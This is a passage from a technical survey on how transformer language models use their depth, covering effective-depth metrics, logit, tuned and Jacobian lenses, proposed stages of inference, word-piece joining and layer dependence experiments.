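Models with random weights score about the same as trained ones. A randomly initialised Llama 3.1 8B has a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of about 1.1, compared with 1.5 after training, and for OLMo-2 7B the two scores are almost equal. The gap of OLMo-2 13B stayed at 40–43% from initialisation to 5 trillion training tokens. A model gains nearly all its abilities during training, so a score that barely changes over that period can't be a good measure of how much the model uses its layers.

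Gahtan and colleagues trained 12-layer character-level models on Shakespeare, multiplying the residual stream by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each sublayer's output. With the usual $\gamma = 1$, the effective depth $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ was 1.1. At $\gamma = 0.25$ it rose to 3.2, the highest in the experiment, but the model learned little more than how often each character occurs.

$D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is also a poor predictor of which layers can be removed from a model. Gahtan and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3.1 8B by how much removing each one changed $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Skipping two layers chosen this way raised perplexity from 4.6 to 662, while skipping two chosen by Block Influence raised it only to 5.8.

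### Small updates that decide the answer

Block Influence does better in that comparison, but a small update can still be essential. Suppose the stream is $(100, 0)$ and a layer adds 1 to the second number if the answer is yes and subtracts 1 if it is no. This changes the stream's direction by about half a degree. If the next layer multiplies the second number by 200, the small update determines the output, because without it the second number would stay at 0.

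Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved a general version of this. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any positive Block Influence score, however small, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and has one layer with that score, the lowest in the model. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. In their construction, later layers amplify the layer's small change, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

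The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such layers, but layer 16 of the original OLMo comes close to being one. It changes the stream's direction very little, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets and left the model at chance on a set of science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues also compared Block Influence with the loss of accuracy for the 28 middle layers of three models. The strength of the correlation was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounted for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy loss.

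The size of an update has some predictive value. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the relative change in the stream and the loss of accuracy in a Qwen model that combines attention with an alternative that needs less compute. The first layer changed the stream far more than any other, which may explain part of the correlation. The correlation was weaker in a Falcon model.

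Block Influence also misses differences between tasks. It ranks OLMo's layers similarly on every dataset, but removing layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of programming tasks. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B using angular distance, its HellaSwag score fell as soon as they began removing layers. The score did not fall immediately when they chose layers by their measured effect on accuracy.

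The same problem affects half the layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Updates are much smaller in the second half of the model, but when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time and measured the largest change in the output probabilities at any token, the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones.

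## When the prediction becomes readable, and what late layers do to it

Researchers study the effect of late layers' small updates by reading off a prediction at an intermediate layer and comparing it with the final one.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

With $W$ for the output head's matrix, the model's final scores can be written from any layer $l$ as

$$\mathrm{scores} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1}(a_j + m_j)\Big)\,W$$

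The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the remaining updates:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W$$

A softmax then gives the prediction the model would make without layer $l$ and those after it. In GPT-2, these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one. The lens works badly in some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the last input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average probabilities over the vocabulary differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

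One cause is that the missing updates may not average out to zero. Another is that the stream can hold the same feature in different directions at different layers, while the output head expects the format of the last one. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

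The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's prediction $q_l$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction $p$, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The tuned lens predicts text better than the logit lens in every model they tested, but its training target creates a different problem. If "Texas" in the stream usually leads to "Austin" in the output, the lens can learn to read one as the other before the model has made the step. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation, raises this concern and sticks mainly to the logit lens.

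Studies of depth use the KL divergence as one measure of distance from the final prediction. The other is the share of the five most probable tokens that the two predictions have in common. Both can look good before the model has an answer. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary finally gives an exam answer B a probability of 0.7, and A, C and D 0.1 each:

| Prediction at the lens | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
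|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 50,000 tokens | 14.3 bits | About 0 |
| Equal probability for A, B, C and D | 0.6 bits | At least 0.8 |
| The final prediction | 0 bits | 1 |

By the second row, the divergence has fallen by more than 95%, but the model's prediction has only narrowed to four possible letters.

### Where convergence begins, and three thresholds

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. The KL divergence started to fall and the overlap to rise sharply near the middle of the stack, around the layer where updates shrink and their cosine with the stream turns positive. They concluded that the second half is "merely doing incremental updates" that refine the predicted distribution. They consider this wasteful because most practical tasks depend only on the few most probable tokens.

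Hu and colleagues turned these curves into numbers. Besides the change of sign in the cosine, they marked the layer where the KL divergence drops below half its maximum and the layer where the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. For the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the three thresholds give these effective depths as a share of the stack:

| Threshold | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
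|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine turns positive | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence below half its maximum | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Top-five overlap above 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The model has 17 to 20 unused layers according to the cosine, three to six according to the KL divergence, and two to four according to the overlap. Anyone who quotes an effective depth for this model therefore has to say which threshold it comes from.

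Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different points on the curves. The change of sign marks the start of a phase, while the divergence reaches half its maximum well into the convergence. A divergence that starts falling at layer 45 and reaches half its maximum at layer 60 would fit both findings.

The halfway mark also depends on how inaccurate the lens is at its worst layer. If the divergence is 20 bits in the first layer and 9 in the next, the second layer already passes the threshold, whatever happens in later layers. This may have happened in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. Its effective depth by KL divergence was 25 of 28 layers on AIME problems but only two on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that both lens measures are somewhat unstable. They also used the uncorrected logit lens, so a late threshold could mean that the content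 is already in the stream and only changes to the output head's format late.

### Top tokens settle in order

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) examined when each place in the ranking of predicted tokens becomes final. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 60,000 tokens of news text. In one example, "toy" held first place from layer 44, "ball" held second from layer 45 and "ribbon" held third from layer 46. On average, the top five tokens settled in order of rank, though the agreement between a token's rank and when it settled was only moderate. They excluded tokens whose top prediction settled in the last 15% of the layers.

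Lioubashevski and colleagues suggest that the model performs a series of separate tasks, fixing the top token first, then the second, and so on. A simple classifier applied to the residual stream was 91% accurate at identifying which of five tasks the model was on, compared with 20% for guessing. They also took pairs of positions with the same final prediction, one of which settled much earlier than the other, and moved the state from the early position into the other's forward pass. If the state came from the layer where the prediction had settled, or a later one, the prediction usually settled immediately at the other position. States from earlier layers almost never had this effect. They argue that such sharp transitions challenge the idea of gradual refinement.

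But gradual refinement could produce the same order. Suppose the top four tokens have scores of 10, 7, 6 and 5.5. If later layers can still shift each score by up to 0.8, the lower three tokens can change places, but the first will stay first. Once the layers that remain can shift each score by at most 0.4, only the third and fourth tokens can still change places. Likewise, if a transplanted state already gives one token a safe lead, that token would stay first without any switch between tasks. Lioubashevski and colleagues found much the same order in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, which can't have learned a series of tasks.

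Their results show that layers can matter after the top prediction has settled. When that prediction was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. Easier contexts may account for some of this difference. Still, programs often sample from several likely tokens, and a test that checks only the top one would miss any harm to the others.

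### Early guesses and later revision

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied what happens before the prediction settles in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the top thousand make up 35–40%.

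At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these common-token predictions and nearly all of the first layer's rare-token predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little context to work with, so the safest prediction is a common word such as "the", which later layers replace as they bring in context and stored facts.

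These guesses could come from the tuned lens rather than the model. The lens is trained to match the final prediction, so its best output is average word frequencies when the stream holds no useful information. The logit lens instead shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode those layers. To test the tuned lens for bias, they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This makes a simple training bias less likely, at least for that token.

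The flip rate also suggests that the first layer's state contains some information about the context. "The" makes up only 4–5% of the text, so a lens that always predicted it would probably match the final prediction less often than the observed 20%. But this doesn't show that later layers use an early prediction and correct it. They could equally well build the final prediction from other information in the stream, while the lens decodes the most likely next token at each layer.

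Gupta and colleagues then compared kinds of token by the average layer at which the eventual prediction first reached the top of the ranking. Both models in the table have 32 layers, and the facts include only those the model recalled correctly:

| Predicted token | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | About 5 | About 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | About 20 | About 20 |
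| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

They conclude that easier tokens need fewer layers. The word-class result partly repeats the frequency result, because a lens that predicts common words in the early layers will be right early whenever the answer is a common word. Counting from the last time the token became the top prediction, which removes lucky early guesses, gave a similar order. The ranking by difficulty does not fit every case, since in Pythia a one-token fact appears earlier than an ordinary noun or verb.

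In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia's top-ranked prediction at layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is hard to predict because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. A simpler explanation for the drop from first to third is that the model's input includes the tokens it has already written, and "City" is easy to predict after "New York". When the model gave a wrong answer, later tokens still tended to reach the top rank at earlier layers than the first, but longer answers took more layers than one-token answers only when the model was correct.

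The third case study used tasks with fixed options, including MMLU and sentiment classification, with four worked examples in each prompt. The valid options rose to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the layers, and the later layers determined which of them ranked first. On MMLU, Pythia's leading option kept changing, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On sentiment, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

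Gupta and colleagues checked this division without a lens. At a chosen layer, they replaced the state at the answer position of an MMLU question with the state from a sentiment question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they did it in a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the models, the switch happened close to the layer that the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed it too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top tokens.

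### Do late layers only refine?

Refinement means adjusting a prediction or feature that is already in the residual stream, while composition means building a new result out of intermediate ones. The lens results show that the prediction changes gradually in late layers, but not how the layers compute the changes, so they don't establish that late layers only refine and do not compose.

In the MMLU experiment, the late layers narrow four candidates down to one. This changes the KL divergence only slightly, but it determines which answer the model gives. The lens cannot show whether the late layers make this choice using results from earlier layers, or use attention to copy a choice that the model has already made at another position.

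*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes late-layer computation that clearly depends on context. A 28-layer model received prompts with an instruction not to use a particular word. Through layer 21, the logit lens gave the word almost no probability. In layers 22 to 27, the probability rose and then fell when the model obeyed, and kept rising when it failed. Without the instruction, the prompts on which it had obeyed and those on which it had failed looked the same. So the last quarter of the layers determined whether the model followed the instruction.

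A late layer may even carry out the main step of a factual lookup. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "the capital of France is". The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. At the answer position, the country became readable with the logit lens at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. The layer 10 MLP caused this change, although decoding its output alone gave both words a probability of about zero. Lv and colleagues found that part of this output moves the residual stream away from the country's direction and towards the capital's. The MLP thus turns one intermediate result into another in the second-to-last layer. However, an attention head in layer 9 already supplies some capitals, so layer 10 may partly amplify an answer that has begun to form.

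The lens can also miss an answer that is in the stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to recover facts about the input from each layer of vision-language models did best at an intermediate layer when given the residual stream, but at the last layer when given the lens's vocabulary scores. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which vectors taken from a model could steer its answers in 5 of 72 cases where the logit lens, the tuned lens and a small trained network had all failed to decode the answer. If the answer is present before any lens can read it, the late layers may do less than the curves suggest and merely put it into a form the output head can use.

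A newer method, the Jacobian lens, tries to read what a state will lead to. It replaces the missing layers with their average linear effect:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

and decodes $J_l h_l$ with the output head. The average runs over many prompts and over the current and later positions, so the lens can pick up words that the model is inclined to produce further on. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way up Claude Sonnet 4.5. Content can therefore be readable well before the next-token prediction has converged. But readable content is not necessarily in use, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out about the logit lens. To show that later layers use it, an experimenter has to change it and watch the output.

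Some late layers make a good prediction less sharp, so the word "refine" can also mislead. In the capital-city prompts, the last layer of GPT-2 small lowered the probability of the correct answer. Its attention heads added common tokens such as "and", and its MLP pushed the residual stream towards an average over the vocabulary. When Lv and colleagues suppressed both effects, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. They found the same mechanism in models up to Llama 2 7B and explain it as protection against the high training loss from confident errors. A measure based on rank can miss this drop, since the capital may stay ranked first while its probability falls.

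*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a more harmful case: models asked to count characters encode the correct number, then suppress it in the last layers. In multilingual tests, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found intermediate layers whose confidence matched their accuracy better than the final layer's did, and improved the confidence estimates by averaging their predictions. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes DoLa, which instead contrasts the predictions of different layers to make a model's answers more factual. Late layers evidently improve some predictions and worsen others.

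Evidence from reasoning models suggests that late changes matter. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens whose logit-lens prediction first came close to the final one in about the last 15% of layers. In one response, words like "and" settled early, while the tokens after "+" and "=" and the final answer settled late. Responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but ranged from −0.66 to 0.98, and each was calculated from only five group averages. These correlations also can't establish whether the late layers produced the correct answers.

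Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, summed the updates between two layers and fed the result back into the lower one, so that the model could process the same tokens again with this information. In Gemma 3 4B, feeding the updates between layers 9 and 18 back into layer 9 lowered perplexity from 23.7 to 21.9, while feeding back layer 9's own state raised it slightly. A version that learned which updates to reuse improved accuracy on multi-hop questions by an average of 4.7 points. The updates therefore contain information that earlier layers can use. But in the four models for which Ye and colleagues report the best pair of layers, the upper layer was only 42–73% of the way up the stack, so the results are little evidence about the last quarter.

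### What would separate refinement from composition

A more decisive experiment would change an intermediate result and leave the rest of the stream alone. Take the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. At layer $m$, the experimenter replaces "Texas" with "California" at every position and runs the remaining layers:

- If the answer becomes "Sacramento", some layer from $m$ upwards still uses the state to find its capital, which is composition.
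- If the answer remains "Austin", but replacing "Austin" in the stream at layer $m$ changes it, the model had found the capital below $m$. The layers above only move or adjust it.

Repeating this for each layer would show where composition ends for this question. Lindsey and colleagues made a replacement of the first kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they did it to establish the two-step route, not to find its last layer. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could also produce a result in between. The experimenter would then have to measure how much of the answer's score changes with the state.

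Training a probe to detect "Austin" at layer $m$ is a weaker test. If the stream contains only "Texas", the probe can learn the capital of Texas from its training examples and output an answer that the model has not yet computed. Training the probe on some states and testing it on others reduces this risk.

Skipping a layer and measuring how later updates change is also a weaker test of composition, because a layer that corrects earlier errors also responds when an earlier one is removed. Small changes in the later updates count against both composition and correction, but large changes don't show which of the two the later layer was doing.

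## Stages of inference across the layers

The claim that late layers mainly refine a prediction is part of a broader idea that a model's layers fall into a few consecutive groups, which researchers call stages of inference, and that each group does its own kind of work. A division into stages is correct only if the groups do different work and come in a fixed order because later groups need what earlier ones produce. Independent measures must also put the boundaries in roughly the same places, because otherwise any gradual change across the layers could be divided into arbitrary stages.

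### Four proposed stages

The best-known division comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. Lad and colleagues proposed it after finding that models tolerate changes to their middle layers much better than changes at the ends of the stack. The revised version covers 16 models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Stage | Position | Work | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
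| Detokenization | First layers | Joins word pieces into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Builds features of meaning from context | MLPs, according to earlier work on stored facts |
| Prediction ensembling | Midpoint to roughly the last tenth | Turns features into candidates for the next token | "Prediction neurons" in the MLPs |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Removes features and candidates that no longer fit | "Suppression neurons" and large MLP outputs |

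An idealised example follows the last token of "The hotel has closed for refurbishments" through all four stages. It assumes that the tokenizer splits the last word into "refurb", "ish" and "ments". At "ments", the residual stream initially represents only an ending, which could equally belong to "investments". Attention then brings in "refurb" and "ish", so that the vector represents the whole word. The next layers add features such as building work and the reason for a closure. After the midpoint, groups of neurons raise the scores of plausible continuations, such as "until" or a full stop. The last layers lower the scores of poor candidates, which sharpens the distribution.

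To study detokenization, Lad and colleagues compared sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, an attention head in layer 2 moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token. Across the models, early heads put much of their attention on the nearest tokens, and this share fell in deeper layers.

The evidence for feature engineering comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream. The probe classified whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. At the peak, the logit lens still gave a very uncertain next-token prediction, so the word's meaning was readable well before the lens gave a confident one.

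The boundary at the midpoint rests largely on types of neuron. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying this vector by the output head's matrix $W$ gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token:

$$\mathrm{effect} = w_{\mathrm{out}}\,W$$

A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network, are most common at about 85% of its depth and become less common in the last 10%. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers, where the MLP outputs are also largest.

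"Ensembling" means that prediction neurons work in groups. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that used several prediction neurons did better than those that used one, and occasionally better than the model's own top prediction. The comparison with the model favoured the probes because they had to recognise only one ending. The team tested sharpening by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final prediction less uncertain, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

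These signs are less independent than they look because the neuron types and the logit lens both depend on the output head's matrix. An early neuron that promotes a token in a format the output head can't decode would not count as a prediction neuron. The agreement between the two measures at the midpoint could therefore partly reflect where the stream takes on the output head's format, rather than where a new kind of computation begins.

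Csordás and colleagues criticise the evidence from attention. Less attention to the previous five tokens might mean that heads attend to tokens further back, or to more tokens at once, rather than that the model has finished gathering context. They also note that attention's contribution relative to the MLP falls only slightly and gradually.

Lad and colleagues also found blocks of layers with similar states, as measured by CKA. Some of this pattern would appear even without stages. If each layer added an unrelated update of equal size, the states after layers 16 and 32 would be as similar as those after layers 1 and 2, so the later layers would look like one large block.

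### How models join word pieces

Detokenization now has more direct evidence than the other three stages. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B stores as single tokens. They compared the state at the last piece with the state of the intact word in the second-to-last layer. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split as "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split as "err" and "or".

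Both words end in the piece "or", so the difference must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the final state moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they number from 0) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. The same operation on ordinary two-word phrases closed only 6%.

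They also used pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Two steps therefore run in series within a single layer. Attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP then combines it with the piece already there.

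Longer words take more layers to complete. Two-piece words were 80% complete by layer 2, and six-piece words by layer 6. The positions in between relay information in a chain. Each is active for two or three layers, starting about one layer after the position before it, so the order of the layers clearly matters within this stage.

All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested use the same two steps, but the number of layers depends on how the model encodes the positions of tokens:

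- Models with rotary encodings, which give attention the distance between tokens, take 1 to 5 layers.
- Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position take 5 to 10.
- BLOOM 7B1, which reduces attention in proportion to distance, lies in between.

This is probably because a head with access to the distances between tokens can find the previous token directly, though Busigin and Pinter have not tested this explanation. Where the first stage ends therefore depends on a design choice as well as on depth.

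Busigin and Pinter's results also separate two signs that Lad and colleagues list together. Skipping the first layer is catastrophic, but in Llama 2 7B no information passes between the pieces of a word until the second layer. The first layer must therefore matter for another reason, such as extending the embedding. Busigin and Pinter could not study words with no single-token form, including most rare names and technical terms, though joining the pieces probably matters most for these words.

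### Mixing, compression and refinement

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers into three phases. In the first 20%, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85%, mixing largely stops and the states become compressed. In the last 15%, the model refines the information at each token for the next prediction.

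Once an early MLP writes massive activations into the first token's state, many attention heads start to put most of their attention on that token, which researchers call an attention sink. The vectors these heads copy from the first token are close to zero, so the heads add almost nothing to the states of other tokens. Attention sinks offer another explanation for the fall in attention to nearby tokens that Lad and colleagues observed.

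Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression with an entropy. Let $X$ hold the states at one layer, with a row for each token, and let $\sigma_j$ be its singular values, which give its extent along its main directions. Then

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy is low when one direction dominates. Write $M$ for the squared length of the first token's state, $R$ for the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ for the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The total along that direction is $M + \alpha R$, and the largest singular value can't fall below it:

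$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens with states of length 1, and a first token with a state of length 1,000. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 1,000, so $p_1$ is at least 0.999 even if $\alpha$ is zero.

The bound holds however varied the other 1,000 states are, so a fall in this entropy doesn't show that the model has compressed its information about the rest of the text. The effect on attention is more informative. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token only in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of attention heads with a sink dropped from 85–100% to zero.

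This account has a sharper early boundary than the four-stage one. In Pythia 410M, the massive activations always appear at layer 5, whatever the text. They emerge after about 1,000 training steps and persist, so training produces the boundary. The boundary varies between models, and in some the mixing phase is a single layer.

The later boundary is more gradual. Starting 40–60% of the way through the layers, the hidden states of ordinary tokens grow in magnitude until the first token's state is no longer much larger than theirs. Attention then shifts to the current token or the one before it, except in models without rotary encodings, which return to mixing information more broadly across tokens.

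Not every transformer has the middle phase. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that a standard model follows the three phases, but models with gated attention show no clear drop in entropy and have much weaker sinks. A gate can reduce a head's output directly, which may make the sink unnecessary.

Mixing roughly matches detokenization, and the final refinement roughly matches sharpening. The compression phase, however, covers most of both feature engineering and prediction ensembling, so the midpoint boundary that Lad and colleagues draw between those two stages falls inside it. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read answers from intermediate layers with the logit lens, accuracy on multiple-choice questions also changed near the midpoint, staying flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rising. They don't count this as a boundary because the massive activations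 neither appear nor disappear there, so the number of stages depends on which measure defines them.

### Order between groups and within them

Stages could explain why models tolerate having middle layers removed or swapped, even though some computations have to happen in order. The order of the stages might matter, but the order of layers within a stage might matter very little.

In a 32-layer model with groups of 3, 13, 13 and 3 layers, for example, only three of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers lie across a boundary. Swapping one of those pairs puts just one layer from each of the two adjoining groups on the wrong side. Most swaps of neighbouring layers would therefore look harmless even if the model needed all four groups in strict order.

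In the extreme case, the layers of a group $G_k$ need nothing from one another and can all work on the same input:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \sum_{i \in G_k} F_i(h_k)$$

The longest chain would then have four steps instead of 32. Real models are far from this extreme. In the experiments with parallel pairs, Llama 2 7B needed about 25 of its 32 layers in sequence to keep its score on exam questions, at least without retraining.

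Layers that can be swapped may still need to run in sequence. Suppose two layers have identical weights, and each replaces a place with the larger place that contains it. Together they turn Dallas into Texas and then Texas into the United States, the kind of repeated step that looped models rely on. Swapping the two layers changes nothing, but running them in parallel produces only Texas. Interchangeable layers therefore reduce the number of serial steps only if they can also run in parallel.

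Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared each moved layer's output with the outputs in the intact model. In the layers they assign to feature engineering, a moved MLP's output was closer to the usual output of the layer it had replaced than to its own. After the midpoint, a moved MLP still produced its own usual output, which had little in common with its neighbours'.

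Swaps may thus be harmless for different reasons in the two halves. Before the midpoint, an MLP's update seems to depend on how far the stream has developed, as expected in a chain of small refinements. After the midpoint, the MLPs seem to perform separate functions that could run in parallel. This fits the results for Llama 2 7B, whose exam score held up when pairs from layer 14 upwards ran in parallel but fell when earlier layers were also paired. But the evidence covers only MLPs in two small models, and the attention heads in the second half behaved differently in each model.

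A better test would compare moving a layer within a group to moving it the same distance across a boundary. If stages are real, crossing the boundary should do much more harm. The closest existing result is that Qwen3-8B collapsed when a skipped block included layers on both sides of layer 6, which is consistent with an early boundary in that model.

### Where the boundaries fall

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) used a different measure to locate the boundaries between stages in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models, identified the directions in the residual stream that each lens corrects most, and measured how much these directions overlap between neighbouring layers. On average, the overlap rose until about 20% of the depth, levelled off, and began to fall at about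 79%.

The method looks for exactly one boundary in each half of the stack, so it always produces three stages. The accuracy of the lens also rose smoothly across both boundaries. A more useful result is that the first and last stages have almost the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, while the middle stage grows. If that is right, fixed percentages of depth can't describe the stages in all models, because five layers are 21% of a 24-layer model but 8% of a 64-layer one.

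Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens to divide Claude's layers into three stages, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% of the depth. In the first stage, the lens's readings are mostly noise. In the middle stage, where the lens is most informative, it shows abstract concepts that persist across neighbouring tokens. In the last stage, it mostly shows the next token.

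All these measures came from one lens, so the researchers added a test that does not need it. They blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it lay close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This is some of the best evidence for a real boundary, because the change appears in how the model processes its input. However, the transition is more gradual in some models, and the researchers note that sampling only some layers makes it look sharper than it is.

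| Source | Boundaries (share of depth) | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Early layers, about 50%, about 90% | Skipping, probes, neuron types |
| Csordás and colleagues | About 50% | Size and direction of updates, logit lens |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Up to 20%, about 85% | State of the first token, attention |
| Lombardo and colleagues | About 20%, about 79% | Directions corrected by the tuned lens |
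| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | About 38%, about 92% | Jacobian lens, blended inputs |

Most of these accounts agree that the first and last layers differ from the rest, but not on where the differences begin. Several measures support a change at the midpoint, but this would fit two stages, four stages or a continuous change that is fastest in the middle. It therefore can't confirm the other two boundaries that Lad and colleagues propose.

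The stage names also describe averages over tokens. A single-token word has no pieces to join. Words like "the" tend to reach the top of the tuned lens's ranking many layers before ordinary nouns do, so the same layer can adjust a prediction at one position while building features at another. GPT-2 small looks up capitals in its second-to-last layer, where the four-stage account predicts sharpening. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that several stages may occur within one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths. A model with four stages on average could therefore take many more than four serial steps on a particular token.

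## Whether later layers depend on earlier ones

A fixed order of stages makes sense only if later layers use what earlier ones wrote. Layer $j$ depends on an earlier layer $i$ if $i$'s update changes what $j$ writes. Every chain of serial steps involves this dependence, because a layer that would write the same update without the earlier one isn't building on its result. But dependence doesn't always indicate a chain of serial steps, since a layer can also respond to an earlier one by correcting its errors.

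### Skipping a layer and comparing later updates

Csordás and colleagues measured dependence in Llama 3.1 70B by running each prompt twice, once normally and once without layer $s$. Let $h_l$ and $\bar h_l$ be the residual streams that enter a later layer $l$ in the two runs. The relative change in that layer's update is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

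The measure is 0 if removing layer $s$ leaves layer $l$'s update unchanged, 1 if layer $l$ then writes nothing, and 2 if it writes the exact opposite update. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens in ten GSM8K problems, because some layers might matter only at the rare token that needs a deep computation. A low maximum is therefore stronger evidence that layer $l$ depends little on layer $s$ than a low average would be, but a single token can produce a high maximum.

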